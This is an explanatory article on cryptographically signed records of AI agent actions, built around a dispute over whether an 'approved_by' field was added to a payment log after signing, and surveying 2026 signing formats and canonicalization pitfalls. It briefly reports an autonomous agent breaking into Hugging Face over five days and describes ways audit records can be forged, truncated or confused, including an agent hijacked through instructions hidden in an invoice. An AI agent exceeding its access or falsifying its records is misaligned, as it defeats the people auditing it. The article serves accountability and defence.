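# Signed Records of AI Actions: How Public-Key Verification Shows That No Field Was Added After Signing

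## What a signed record of an AI action is

A signed record of an AI action is a structured description of one thing an AI agent did, together with a digital signature that other people can check. An agent here is an AI system that acts through software tools, for example by sending a payment or editing a file. The operator is the party that runs the agent and usually keeps its logs. The record consists of named fields, each with a value, such as the tool used or the time of the action. Some specifications call the signed record a receipt. It is meant to let a customer, an auditor or a court check what the operator hands over without having to trust the operator.

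### A dispute over one field

Suppose a company hires an operator whose agent pays the company's suppliers. The contract requires a named employee to approve every payment above €1,000. On 14 September 2026 the agent pays a supplier €4,800. In October the company's accountant asks who approved the payment, and the operator produces this line from its log:

```
{"time": "2026-09-14T09:12:30Z", "tool": "send_payment",
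 "amount_cents": 480000, "currency": "EUR",
 "payee": "supplier-117", "approved_by": "m.keller"}
```

Keller remembers no such request. The company suspects that the operator added the last field after the accountant's question.

The line would look the same whether the operator's software wrote `approved_by` in September or an employee typed it in during October. File dates and backups help little if the operator controls those too. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) points out that agent logs in general are written by the operator whose conduct is in question, who can also change them. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) adds that a malicious or compromised operator can also leave entries out without anyone noticing. This is a problem for an honest operator too, because it cannot clear itself with a file it could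 have edited.

Many logs would not contain the disputed field at all. According to *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), traditional logs of financial transactions typically capture only the execution ("payment executed") and do not clearly link it to approvals or to the user's intent. In the paper's other example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight, the agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. Each party has its own logs, but the user cannot find out whose agent was at fault.

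Vendors face the same problem when they sell. Brian Kuan, who wrote the open-source agent recorder halo-record, said that a vendor who shows a prospective customer only its own records and expects to be believed "breaks the oldest rule in assurance" (Zorz, 2026, *Halo-record*).

### Hashes and commitments

A hash function takes a string of bytes of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, the function used in both Farley's and Sahu's formats, returns 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a digest.

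If the operator had sent the company the digest of the log line on 14 September, the company could easily resolve the dispute by hashing the line it received in October and comparing the two digests. A digest that stays with the operator is much weaker evidence, because whoever edits the line can compute a new digest to match. Halo-record has this weakness. It writes each action as one line that includes the hash of the line before, so an edit to one line breaks the hashes that follow, and anyone can check them without a key. But as Zorz points out, an operator can delete a day's records and recompute the rest, and the file will again be consistent. An operator could hide an added `approved_by` field the same way. Kuan's remedy is a witness, a party outside the operator's control that regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash.

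The digest sent on 14 September would have been a simple commitment, which is a short value that fixes some data now and lets its owner reveal the data later. A commitment can also keep the data secret until then. If the company does not want every auditor to see Keller's name, the recording software can hash the name together with a random value, called a salt, and put only the digest in the record. To reveal the name later, the company gives the auditor the name and the salt, and the auditor hashes them together and checks the result against the digest in the record. Names are easy to guess, so without the salt an auditor could hash every name on the staff list until one matched. Farley requires a separate salt of at least 16 bytes for each field that a record commits to in this way.

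### Why a shared key is not enough

One way to stop an outsider from recomputing a digest is to mix a secret key into it. The usual construction is HMAC, a hash-based message authentication code. For a key *k* and a message *m* it is

HMAC(*k*, *m*) = H((*k* ⊕ opad) ‖ H((*k* ⊕ ipad) ‖ *m*)),

where H is the hash function, *k* has been padded to the hash function's block length, ‖ joins two strings, ⊕ combines them bit by bit (exclusive or), and ipad and opad are fixed constants. The operator attaches the resulting code to the record. To check it, someone else computes the same formula and compares the results.

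That person needs *k*, and anyone who has *k* can compute a valid code for any message. HMAC works well between two parties who trust each other and fear only outsiders, but it fails in the payment dispute. If only the operator holds the key, the company cannot check anything. If the company holds it too, the company could have forged the record, and an arbitrator cannot tell which of them created it.

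### Signing and verifying

A digital signature splits the key in two. The signer generates a key pair, consisting of a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. There are two operations:

- Sign(private key, *m*) produces a signature *s*.
- Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) returns "valid" or "invalid".

The public key can be used to check a signature but not to make one. The company, its auditor and an arbitrator can therefore all hold it without gaining the ability to forge a signature. Farley and Sahu both build on Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme with 32-byte public keys and 64-byte signatures.

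For the payment, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The operator's software fills in the fields when the agent acts.
2. It turns the fields into one exact string of bytes, following a fixed rule (canonicalization) so that everyone else gets the same string from the same fields.
3. It signs those bytes and attaches the signature to the record.
4. In October the company rebuilds the bytes from the fields it received and runs Verify with the operator's public key.

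If the September record had no `approved_by` field and someone inserted one later, the company's bytes in step 4 will differ from the bytes in step 3, and the check will fail. To pass the check, the forger needs a signature over the new bytes, and only someone with the private key can produce one.

In this dispute, however, the suspect is the operator, who probably holds the private key. The operator can create a new record in October that includes the field, and sign it with a valid signature. A signature therefore protects a record only from the moment of signing, which may be much later than the payment. The company is in a far stronger position if it received its copy in September, because it can then show two different records of the same payment, both valid under the operator's key, and the operator cannot say that the company forged either of them.

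Some formats add a second party's key for this reason. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) lets the caller of a tool co-sign the record of the call. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) has the authorizing user sign before the agent acts, and the result is published in an append-only log. Under Nelson's scheme, the operator would need a signature Keller had made in advance and could not supply it by editing a field.

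### Self-verifying records

A record is self-verifying if checking it requires only the record and a public key, without contacting the operator. In Sahu's account, this requirement shapes the whole format because some sites have no network connection, and an auditor in a dispute cannot assume that an online checking service is honest. An auditor can also still check the record if the operator refuses to cooperate or goes out of business.

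The term can mislead, because the public key must come from outside the record. If the company uses a key carried in the record itself, anyone can edit the record, generate a new key pair, sign the edited version and insert the new public key, and the check will still succeed. Farley calls a signature checked this way "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it creates false confidence. After a public stress test of an earlier revision exposed the gap, Farley added a rule against relying on embedded keys. Sahu's records include the public key, but the verifier must compare it with a trust anchor, a key that the verifier already accepts on other grounds. In the payment case, that could be a key printed in the contract.

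### The claim, and what people read into it

If the verifier has the signer's real public key and the signature is valid, every field the signature covers was in the record, with the same name and value, when the signer signed it. Nobody has added, removed or changed a covered field since.

The word "covers" matters, because formats differ in what they sign. In Farley's recommended layout the signature covers everything inside a part of the record called the payload. Sahu's verifiers leave unknown top-level fields out of the signed bytes, so someone could add `approved_by` at the top level and that record's own signature would stay valid. (The next record in the log contains a hash of the entire line, and would expose the change.)

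Nobody can add a field to a signed payload without breaking the signature, but even someone designing a record format can overlook this. The June 2026 revision of Farley's draft listed an optional payload field in which the verifier, when checking the record, was to identify the software that checked it. The August revision removed the field.

A valid signature alone does not establish who signed the record, when they signed it, whether any records are missing, or whether the content is true, although people often assume it does.

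A signature shows that someone used a particular private key. Linking that key to the operator requires separate evidence. The evidence of Keller's involvement is weaker still, because the signer wrote `"m.keller"` in the record and Keller signed nothing. Sahu describes such names as attribution, not authentication.

The time in the record is also the signer's statement. An operator that signs in October can write a September date, and the signature will still verify.

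The company also can't tell from one valid record what other records exist. A later record might show that Keller rejected the payment. Farley observes that operators usually most want to hide the latest record, and that cutting records off the end of a chain leaves the remaining signatures valid. Records can also go missing without any intent to deceive. After an autonomous agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and took roughly 17,600 actions over five days, investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs, Kuan told Zorz.

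Finally, the signer can sign a false statement, or a true one that means less than the reader assumes. Farley defines a spending record that contains an amount, a currency and a decision such as "allow". Farley deliberately leaves out the agent's identity and the chain of delegation, and the record has no field for an approver. If such a record for the €4,800 payment were valid, it would show that the signer recorded the payment as within limits, but not that the money moved or that Keller agreed.

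### The formats of 2026

By early December 2026 there were many formats for signed agent records but no adopted standard. Most are individual Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. These drafts expire after six months unless renewed. The formats are built in similar ways. Sahu cites seven others and says that signing with Ed25519, chaining records by hash and checking them offline are not new. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, and Mih (2026) build on SCITT, an IETF architecture for registering signed statements in transparency logs. Msebenzi (2026) and Sirkkavaara (2026) specify records that outsiders can recompute. Schrock (2026), in *Action Evidence Graphs and Evidence Policy Replay for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-AEG)*, objects that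 no specification defines when a set of such records is sufficient for a purpose like releasing a payment. In May, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, proposed an IETF session on common models for audit records. The IETF declined the request in July, but Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes an AUDIT session at its later meeting in San Francisco. Outside the IETF, the Linux Foundation introduced an open standard called TRACE in August, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*. TRACE covers hardware-attested evidence, which a chip produces about the software running on it.

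| Draft | Revision | Expires unless renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson | June 2026 | 15 December 2026 |
| xkumakichi | June 2026 | 21 December 2026 |
| Mih | June 2026 | 21 December 2026 |
| Schrock | July 2026 | 3 January 2027 |
| Sirkkavaara | July 2026 | 25 January 2027 |
| Msebenzi | July 2026 | 29 January 2027 |
| Toraman | August 2026 | 16 February 2027 |
| Sahu | August 2026 | 17 February 2027 |
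| Farley | August 2026 | 2 March 2027 |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz (architecture only) | September 2026 | 11 March 2027 |

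## Choosing the fields and the signer

The designer of a record has to choose which facts go into it and who will sign it. These choices depend on each other because a signer can attest only to what it can observe. In the payment dispute, the operator's software can attest to which approval rule it applied to the €4,800. The bank that made the payment can attest to the amount and the payee, but it has no information about Keller.

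### The fields

The formats in Farley, Sahu and Msebenzi (2026, *The evidence.\* Family*) all record what the agent did and when, but differ on what else a record must contain. The table compares the access-decision record, one of six record types in Farley's draft, with Sahu's single format and Msebenzi's record of a tool call.

| Fact | Farley | Sahu | Msebenzi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | tool name | action name | tool name |
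| Arguments | optional digest | `params`, any JSON value | digest |
| Result | the same optional digest field | no field | optional digest |
| Policy | optional digest | no field, but `params` can name a rule | no field |
| Outcome | allow, deny, rate_limit or require_approval | success: true or false | executed, blocked, denied, errored or timed_out |
| Time | required | required | required |
| Session | optional | no field | required |
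| Position | optional hash of the previous record | hash of the previous record | number within the session, and hash of the previous record |

None of the three has a dedicated field for the person who approved an action. Under Msebenzi's format, the operator could record that a user made the decision, but not which user. Sahu's `params` field accepts any data, and one of Sahu's published test records uses it to name an approver. The operator could put `"approved_by": "m.keller"` there, and the signature would cover it. A company that may later ask who approved a payment should require such a field in the contract before the first payment.

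Nobody can later use the record to prove a fact that the signer left out. A second record signed in October would be a new statement, made after the dispute began. In *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, Kao (2026) describes records with a fixed number of fields, which the designer chooses when setting up the system. Field *i* is the hash of φᵢ(*E*), an encoding of some aspect of the event *E*. For any two different events *E* and *E*′, at least one field must satisfy φᵢ(*E*) ≠ φᵢ(*E*′). If no field encodes the approver, a payment that Keller approved and an otherwise identical payment that nobody approved produce the same record, and the signature is valid for both.

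xkumakichi describes a gap of this kind. In that format the signature covers the tool's name but not the accompanying information about the tool, so a verifier cannot tell apart two providers or two versions that use the same name. If one version of a payment tool had a fault, the records would not show which payments it had handled.

The arguments are the values the agent passes to the tool, such as the amount and the payee. Farley forbids raw arguments in records, and Sahu advises against including the content an action worked on, because auditors and other outsiders may keep the records for years. A digest can later confirm what the arguments were, but only if someone has kept them. If the operator deletes the payment order and the company has no copy, the company can only guess orders and hash each one. Outsiders can do the same if the digest has no salt.

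The software must also compute the digest from the message it sends. In the *ZeroGate* (2026) design, the component that sends a request hashes the final outgoing message itself instead of relying on the caller's digest of the approved version. No other component may change the message after it is hashed. Otherwise, the agent could get approval for a €48 payment and €4,800 could leave the account, while the record contained the digest of the €48 order with a valid signature.

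The outcome fields differ most. Farley's `decision` field records only the result of the policy check, not whether the payment went through. Msebenzi requires operators to record blocked, denied and failed actions as well as completed ones, because no one can tell from a log of successes whether a safeguard ever stopped anything. If the agent had tried to pay another supplier without approval in August, a record of the blocked payment would be useful evidence that the approval rule was working.

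Session and position fields help a verifier distinguish two identical payments from two copies of one record. Farley's records have no sequence number, and the link to the previous record is optional. A record without a link may be the first in a chain or never have belonged to one, and Farley tells verifiers not to assume either. Msebenzi's signature covers the session identifier and the position, so nobody without the key can move a record to another session unnoticed.

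### Policy digests

Suppose the company learns in October that the operator's software now asks for approval only above €5,000. The operator says the limit was €1,000 in September and shows the company an old policy file. If the September record contains a policy digest, the company can hash the file and compare the result with that digest.

Farley specifies how to compute the digest:

1. Hash each policy file separately with SHA-256.
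2. Build a manifest *M*, which lists the file names and their hashes, sorted by name, and identifies the policy engine and the method used.
3. Compute policy_digest = "sha256:" ‖ hex(SHA-256(JCS(*M*))), where JCS is a standard rule for writing JSON data as bytes and hex writes the result in hexadecimal.

Hashing the files separately avoids the ambiguity of joining them first. Files containing "ab" and "c" join into the same text as files containing "a" and "bc", so different policies could share a digest.

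The comparison works only if the company knows how the operator computed the value. Suppose the operator uses a secret method, such as mixing in an internal customer number. The company hashes the file, gets a different value, and is told that the operator's method is different. It cannot tell whether the value in the record came from the file with the €1,000 limit, a file with a €5,000 limit, or no file. Farley calls such a value "an opaque label, not a commitment", because the verifier must again trust the operator, this time about the policy.

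Early versions of Farley's own software, protect-mcp, had this problem. They computed the digest differently for each policy engine and kept only 16 hexadecimal characters, or 64 bits. An operator can find two policies with the same 64-bit digest in about 2³² attempts, which an ordinary computer can manage. The operator could then show auditors a strict policy while using a lax one.

The verifier needs the policy text as well as the method. Farley asks issuers to publish it at a web address that contains the digest, so that anyone can download it and repeat the calculation. The company should keep its own copy, since the operator controls the website. If the digests match, the verifier knows which policy the signer named, although the software may have applied a different one. The named policy may also be out of date, and Farley requires verifiers to compare it with the policy currently in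 force. But for a payment made in September, the company needs to compare the named policy with the one that should have applied then.

Other drafts treat policy differently. Dembowski (2026) includes a hash of the policy configuration in the signed data, while Toraman lets the issuer decide whether to identify the policy. Msebenzi's records have no policy digest, but they can show whether a denial came from an explicit rule or was the default when no rule produced a decision. Msebenzi's own software does not yet record the default case.

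### Who can still produce a false record

The agent can hold the signing key. In Dembowski's draft the agent's public key also serves as its identity, and in xkumakichi's format the agent signs a record of each tool call. An attacker who takes over such an agent, for example through instructions hidden in an invoice, may be able to make it sign false records. Figuera (2026) points out in *Notarized Agents* that the code that misbehaves then also writes the log. The operator controls the machine, so it can usually access the key too. A second signature from the caller helps only if someone other than the operator controls the caller's key. xkumakichi warns that two signatures under one operator are not equivalent to two independent observers, and that a caller may sign without having seen the result.

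The key can instead belong to the runtime, the software that runs the agent and passes on its tool calls. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes a wrapper that hashes the arguments of each call, forwards the call and hashes the result. A separate local service then signs the two hashes together with an identifier, the tool's name and the time. A hijacked agent can still make a harmful call, but it cannot write the record of that call. Producing a false record requires control of the runtime, which the operator has and an intruder on the same machine might gain. Sahu's signer also runs beside the agent, and Sahu concedes that anyone who can run code with the signer's privileges can produce a log of events that never happened. Gupta argues that the agent cannot act undetected because the signing service rejects calls that bypass the wrapper, but this holds only if the agent has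 no other way to reach the network or the file system.

A proxy is a separate program that relays messages between the agent and its tools. Farley's format is designed for a proxy that handles the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. The proxy's key can stay safe even if an attacker takes over the agent and its runtime. But the operator usually runs the proxy and can use its key to sign anything. Even a proxy that works correctly can sign a false result. If the bank wrongly reports a payment as complete, the proxy will record it as complete, and so would a correctly working agent or runtime.

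Finally, the service that receives the call, such as a bank, can sign. Neither the agent nor the operator can forge the bank's records without the bank's key, but the bank can forge them, alone or in collusion with the operator. For instance, a dishonest service might record work it never did so it can charge for it.

An honest bank can confirm only what it received. If the September payment order included the text "approved by m.keller" and the bank signed a digest of the order, the company could later establish that the operator had not added the text in October, but not whether Keller had approved anything. Proving the approval would require Keller's own signature. Farley's format has an optional `evidence` field that can carry another party's signature, and a verifier may count it as independent only if someone other than the record's signer controls the key. Keller's signature would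 cover a reference but not the rest of the record, so the reference would have to identify this particular payment. Otherwise, the operator could attach the same approval to other payments.

### Sello, a design in which the service signs

Figuera's protocol, Sello, gives the signing key to the service. It distinguishes the operator from the agent's owner, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. In the payment case, the company is the owner and the bank is the service:

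1. The agent receives an authorization token that contains the company's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent cannot substitute a different key.
2. The agent sends the payment order and the token to the bank, which checks the issuer's signature.
3. The bank makes the payment or refuses it.
4. The bank writes a record with an agent identifier derived from the token, the type of action, SHA-256 digests of the input and output, a status (success, error or denied) and the time.
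5. It encrypts the record with the company's public key, then signs the encrypted record and a short header with its own Ed25519 key.
6. It submits the result to a transparency log, an append-only public list, which returns a proof that the entry is in the list.

To find its records, the company hashes the token and queries the log for entries whose headers contain that hash. For each entry, it checks that the right log returned it, verifies the log's proof, looks up the bank's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the record. The operator plays no part in these checks. It also has the token, so it can find the entries, but it cannot read them. Figuera acknowledges that the log could withhold entries from the company.

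Figuera compared Sello with seven other systems on four properties, all of them Sello's own design goals:

| System | Who signs | Service signs | Encrypted to owner | Public log | Owner can find records by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Receipts | agent platform | no | no | no | no |
| Signet | tool server co-signs since version 0.4 | no | partly | no | no |
| Pipelock | separate process run by the operator | no | no | no | no |
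| Agent Passport System | agent | no | no | no | no |
| Farley | proxy | no | no | no | no |
| AgentROA | gateway run by the operator | no | no | yes | no |
| Attested Intelligence | proxy run by the operator | no | no | partly | no |
| Sello | service | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The table makes Sello look more unusual than it is. In Figuera's own description of Signet, the tool server has its own key and signs its responses, which is hard to reconcile with the "no" for signing by the service. The entry for Farley's format is also now out of date, because Farley's August revision lists Rekor, a public transparency log, as an optional place to register records and describes a working proof of concept. Sello is still the only system in the table with all four properties.

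The cryptography adds little time or storage. On an Apple M2 laptop, Figuera measured a median of about 0.45 milliseconds to create a record and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one, including decryption. The slowest 1% took at least 1.5 milliseconds to create and 1.0 milliseconds to verify. A signed record takes up 467 bytes however large the payment order is, because it contains only digests of the input and output. At these speeds, the company could check 100,000 records in about 32 seconds. The times exclude the network connection to a real log, because Figuera used a mock log inside the test program. A service can avoid the network delay by answering the agent first and submitting the record afterwards, but if it crashes in between, the record may never reach the log.

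Figuera considers adoption a much bigger problem than speed, and writes that services "wouldn't" issue such records in 2026. No law requires the records, no customers ask for them, and Figuera puts current adoption at zero. In June 2026 Sello released a Python package that lets a service add signing to a function with one extra line of code once it has set up its keys. The package reduces the work of signing but does not give services a reason to sign.

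Figuera suggests three possible incentives. Regulators could require such records, payment systems could pay only services that issue them, or customers could pay more for services that do. For the regulatory incentive, Figuera points to the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs and their deployers to retain them. But those duties do not fall on a bank or a calendar service merely because someone else's agent calls it.

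The incentive is stronger where services already issue receipts. x402 is a protocol for paying for individual web requests. *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an x402 extension that makes the server sign a receipt for each successful paid request, and tells sellers that receipts can support verified reviews and help in disputes. Each receipt contains the web address, the payer, the payment network and the time, but not the amount, which is in a separate signed offer. If a server has offered the same page at two prices, the receipt alone does not show which one the customer paid, unless the server included the optional transaction identifier.

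AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the payment processor to return a signed receipt whether it accepts or rejects a payment, and the merchant to return a receipt for the purchase. The user also signs an authorization in advance, either for a specific purchase or for limits within which the agent may buy. Under such a scheme, Keller's approval and the processor's receipt would be separate signed documents. But AP2 allows one company to fill several or all of the roles, and signatures from a single company are not independent evidence.

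### The case for signing on the operator's side

An operator can start signing records without asking any service to change. Farley's proxy requires no changes to MCP, and Gupta's wrapper requires none to the tools it surrounds. Gupta tested the full system, including the additional AI models that monitor the agent, and reports an average overhead of less than 6.5%.

The operator's software can also record things that no outside service sees. Msebenzi's format covers shell commands and file edits on the operator's machine, as well as actions that a rule blocked before they reached a service. Sello records none of these. If an agent deleted the company's invoices from a local disk, only a record made on the operator's side could show it.

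If an operator wants to find out whether its agent has been hijacked, it may be enough for a runtime or proxy to sign the records, because the operator has no reason to deceive itself. In the payment dispute, the company suspects the operator, so it should ask for the bank's signature on the payment and Keller's on the approval, and get the operator's records as soon as they are signed.

A company with both the agent's own logs and the services' records can check one against the other, as Figuera suggests. If a call appears in the agent's log but not in the service's records, the agent may have invented it, the service may be hiding it, or whoever runs the log of the services' records may have withheld the entry.

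Such a comparison needs a field that identifies the same action in both records. Farley defines one, `action_ref`, as a hash of the agent's identifier, the type of action, the permissions it requires and the time. It leaves out the arguments, so two records could share an `action_ref` even if one was for €48 and the other for €4,800. The parties also have to agree on the exact time, because a difference of one millisecond changes the hash. For tool calls, Msebenzi instead hashes the tool's name with the digest of the arguments. That would expose the difference in amounts, but two identical payments would have the same hash. Both parties must also turn the same arguments into exactly the same bytes, and xkumakichi warns that different systems may hash equivalent data differently.

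## Turning the record into bytes and signing it

Once the designer has chosen the fields, the software has to turn them into a string of bytes, because a signature algorithm works only on bytes. Most of the formats described so far use JSON, a text format in which an object is a list of named fields inside braces. JSON allows many ways of writing the same data. These two lines are equal as data:

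```
{"tool": "send_payment", "amount_cents": 480000}
{"amount_cents":4.8e5,"tool":"send\u005fpayment"}
```

The fields are in a different order, the second line has no spaces, 4.8e5 is another way to write 480000, and `\u005f` is an escape code for the underscore. A program that reads either line gets the same tool and amount. But the bytes differ, so a signature on one line is invalid for the other.

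Ordinary software routinely rewrites JSON like this, for example when a database stores a record and later exports it. The signer and the verifier therefore need either a rule that turns equal data into identical bytes (canonicalization) or a way to preserve the original bytes.

### The JSON Canonicalization Scheme

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, defined the rule that both Farley and Msebenzi use. The document is number 8785 in the RFC series, where internet standards appear, but it is informational and not itself a standard. It copies the way JavaScript writes text and numbers, so web browsers already contain most of the necessary code. The steps are:

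1. Read the data and check it. No object may contain the same name twice, all text must be valid Unicode, and every number must fit double precision, the 64-bit format that JavaScript uses for numbers.
2. Remove the whitespace between elements. Spaces inside text values stay.
3. Write each character of text as itself, except for quotation marks, backslashes and control characters, which have fixed escape codes. `\u20ac` becomes €, and `\/` becomes /.
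4. Write numbers as JavaScript does. 4.50 becomes 4.5, 2e-3 becomes 0.002, and 1E30 becomes 1e+30.
5. Sort the fields of every object by name, including objects inside other objects. Lists keep their order.
6. Encode the result in UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text as bytes.

For the disputed log line, the result is a single line, broken here to fit the page:

```
{"amount_cents":480000,"approved_by":"m.keller","currency":"EUR",
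"payee":"supplier-117","time":"2026-09-14T09:12:30Z",
"tool":"send_payment"}
```

This is 140 bytes long. Without the `approved_by` field it would be 115 bytes.

Writing numbers is the hardest step. Rundgren and colleagues leave out the algorithm because it is complex and refer programmers to existing code, such as Google's JavaScript engine. A sample spending record in Farley's draft contains the amount 99.50, which JCS writes as 99.5. Accounting software often keeps the final zero, which would produce different bytes. The payment log avoids this problem by recording amounts in cents, as Sahu also recommends.

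Sorting can also go wrong, though rarely. JCS compares names by their 16-bit UTF-16 codes, while Sahu's format sorts some names by their full Unicode numbers. Every common method gives the same order for plain English names, but the test data from Rundgren and colleagues include one name that is an emoji and one that is a Hebrew letter. JCS puts the emoji first because UTF-16 splits it into two codes, the first of which is lower than the Hebrew letter's code. Sorting by full Unicode numbers puts the Hebrew letter first.

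JCS never changes text, and other software must not change it either. The ü in "Müller" can be one character or a u followed by a separate accent, and the two look identical on screen. If a database converts one form to the other, the signature fails. Reformatting a time can also break the signature. In an example from Rundgren and colleagues, a program reads a time ending in `10Z` into a date object and writes it back as `10.000Z`. Software should keep the original text and convert only a copy.

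With these restrictions, a signed record remains ordinary JSON that people and programs can read, and reformatting it does not invalidate the signature. However, all the software involved must follow the same rule. The Internet-Draft *x402-canonicalisation-jcs* (2026), which covers receipts for payments by agents, describes how programs that follow different rules compute different hashes for the same receipt, which verifiers then reject.

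### A fixed field order

In Sahu's format, the signed bytes contain up to seven fields, always in this order: `step_id`, `action_id`, `params`, `success`, `ts_ms`, `actor` and `prev_hash`. The last two are optional. The signer sorts the names inside `params` and always puts `agent` before `user` inside `actor`.

A fixed order is easy to implement for known fields, because the software can fill in a template. But a standard JCS library produces the wrong bytes, because JCS would put `action_id` first and `step_id` fifth. Sahu also forbids exponents in numbers, while JCS requires them from 10²¹ upwards. Anyone who adds a signed field must publish its position in the order, and a verifier without the new position will reject the record. Sahu says the mixture of fixed and sorted parts reflects software already in use, and leaves open whether a later revision should switch to JCS.

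### Signing the transmitted bytes

The signer can avoid canonicalization by sending the exact bytes it signed. The verifier checks the signature on those bytes before reading the fields. Three widely used formats do this.

JSON Web Signature (JWS), an internet standard by Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Signature (JWS)*, encodes the content in base64url, an alphabet of 64 letters, digits and symbols that passes safely through web addresses and other text systems. The object `{"amount_cents":480000}` becomes `eyJhbW91bnRfY2VudHMiOjQ4MDAwMH0`. As Jones and colleagues define it, the signed string is

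BASE64URL(header) ‖ "." ‖ BASE64URL(payload),

where the header names the signature algorithm and the payload is the record. Base64url never contains a period, so nobody can move the boundary between the two parts.

COSE is a standard for signing data in CBOR, a binary format. The signer signs a short CBOR list of a label, the header and the payload, each preceded by its length. Some agent formats put canonical JSON inside a COSE message.

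DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) also relies on lengths. The signed bytes consist of a version label, the length and name of the payload's type, and the length and content of the payload. Farley uses DSSE to submit records to the public log Rekor. With Farley's type name and the 140-byte payment record as the payload, the signed bytes would begin:

```
DSSEv1 39 application/vnd.scopeblind.receipt+json 140 {"amount_cents"
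```

The signature already inside a Farley record covers different bytes, so the signer must make a second one for the DSSE envelope.

| Method | If software reformats the record | Readable without decoding | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCS | signature stays valid | yes | all programs must read and write data identically |
| Fixed order (Sahu) | signature stays valid, but the next record's hash no longer matches | yes | needs code written for this format |
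| JWS | signature fails | no | payload grows by about a third |
| COSE | signature fails | no | needs software for CBOR |
| DSSE | signature fails | no | needs an envelope around the record |

The larger size of JWS matters most for big payloads. *JSON Web Signature (JWS) Unencoded Payload Option* (Jones, 2016) defines a variant that leaves the payload unencoded. Rundgren (2020) announced a hybrid, JWS/CT, which applies JWS to JCS output so that the signed object stays readable. Msebenzi signs the JCS bytes directly, with no header or period, and warns programmers not to treat the records as JWS, because a JWS library would check a different string and reject every record.

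With any of the three transmitted-byte formats, the company must store the message exactly as it arrived, because it cannot check the signature from the field values alone. Storing the original message is also good practice with JCS, because the company can go back to it if a later check fails.

### How records get confused

A duplicate name lets someone without the key change what a program reads from a signed record. Suppose the operator signs a record in which `amount_cents` is 480000, and someone later inserts a second field with the same name in front of it:

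```
{"amount_cents":4800,"amount_cents":480000}
```

When a field name appears twice, JavaScript's standard parser keeps the last value. A verifier that uses this parser drops the inserted field, rebuilds the original bytes and reports a valid signature. If the company's accounting program keeps the first value instead, it reads €48 from the same file. JCS forbids duplicate names, but software can detect them only while it reads the text. The sample code from Rundgren and colleagues starts from data that has already been parsed, so the duplicate is already gone. Signing the transmitted bytes would stop the insertion, but a dishonest signer could still sign a record containing both amounts, and the two programs would read it differently.

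Large integers can make two different records identical:

```
{"transfer_id":9007199254740993}
{"transfer_id":9007199254740992}
```

Double precision can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, which is 9007199254740992, but not the next one. JavaScript reads both lines as the lower number, so a signature on one line is also valid for the other. A verifier written in Python, which keeps whole numbers exact, would get different bytes from the first line. Writing long numbers as text, in quotation marks, avoids the problem. Negative zero causes a similar problem, because JCS writes −0 as 0. In a correction to Rundgren and colleagues' text, the RFC's editors now advise parsers to report −0 as an error.

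An empty field and a missing field are different in JSON:

```
{"approved_by":null,"tool":"send_payment"}
{"tool":"send_payment"}
```

Many databases and programming languages treat a `null` field and a missing field alike. If the operator signs a record with no approver field and the company's software later adds the field with the value `null`, the record fails the check even though nobody tampered with it. Msebenzi requires signers to leave out an optional field that has no value, and Farley has the same rule for the link to a previous record. To record that nobody approved a payment, a designer should use an explicit value such as `"none"`, since a missing field could also mean that the software never checked.

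Finally, a home-made format might skip JSON and simply join the values, which is as ambiguous as joining policy files. With the amount in cents followed by the supplier's number, two different payments give the same string:

```
"4800"   + "00117" = "480000117"
"480000" + "117"   = "480000117"
```

If the software joined the amount and the supplier number with nothing between them, €48 to supplier 00117 and €4,800 to supplier 117 would both become 4800117, and one signature would cover both. Putting a comma between the values helps only if no value can contain a comma. Msebenzi gives a similar example for the value that opens each session's chain of records. If the software joined the version and the session number, version x/0 with session 123 would give the same string as version x/01 with session 23, and someone could move records from one session to the other. Msebenzi's software therefore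 hashes a JSON object with named fields.

### Strict parsing

Msebenzi requires the verifier to check the text before computing any hash. The verifier must reject a record if any object in it, at any depth, contains the same name twice. It must also reject any number that changes when software converts it to double precision and back. This second rule catches the transfer number ending in 993 above and 333333333.33333329, an example from Rundgren and colleagues that JCS would silently round. The rule does not mention negative zero.

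Msebenzi chose this test over a size limit because programmers could disagree about which numbers are "too large", and an attacker could exploit differences between two programs. A record that fails the test gets the verdict UNVERIFIABLE, meaning that the verifier could not complete the check. INVALID means that the verifier found the key and the record failed against it, for instance because the signature was wrong. In either case, the verifier must not accept the record or retry with a more lenient parser.

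Msebenzi's own software does not yet follow the whole rule. It rejects duplicate names and oversized integers written out in digits, but not numbers in exponent form that are too large for double precision, such as 1e400. JavaScript reads 1e400 as infinity. JCS requires software to stop with an error at infinity, so a complete JCS implementation would still reject it. The sample code from Rundgren and colleagues would not, because it omits error handling and uses JavaScript's standard function for writing values, which writes infinity as `null`. A verifier built on that code would accept the same signature for `{"amount_cents":1e400}` and `{"amount_cents":null}`.

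An accounting program should take its values from the verifier's output. If it opens the original file with a different parser, the verifier's strict parsing does not protect it.

### A signature worked through

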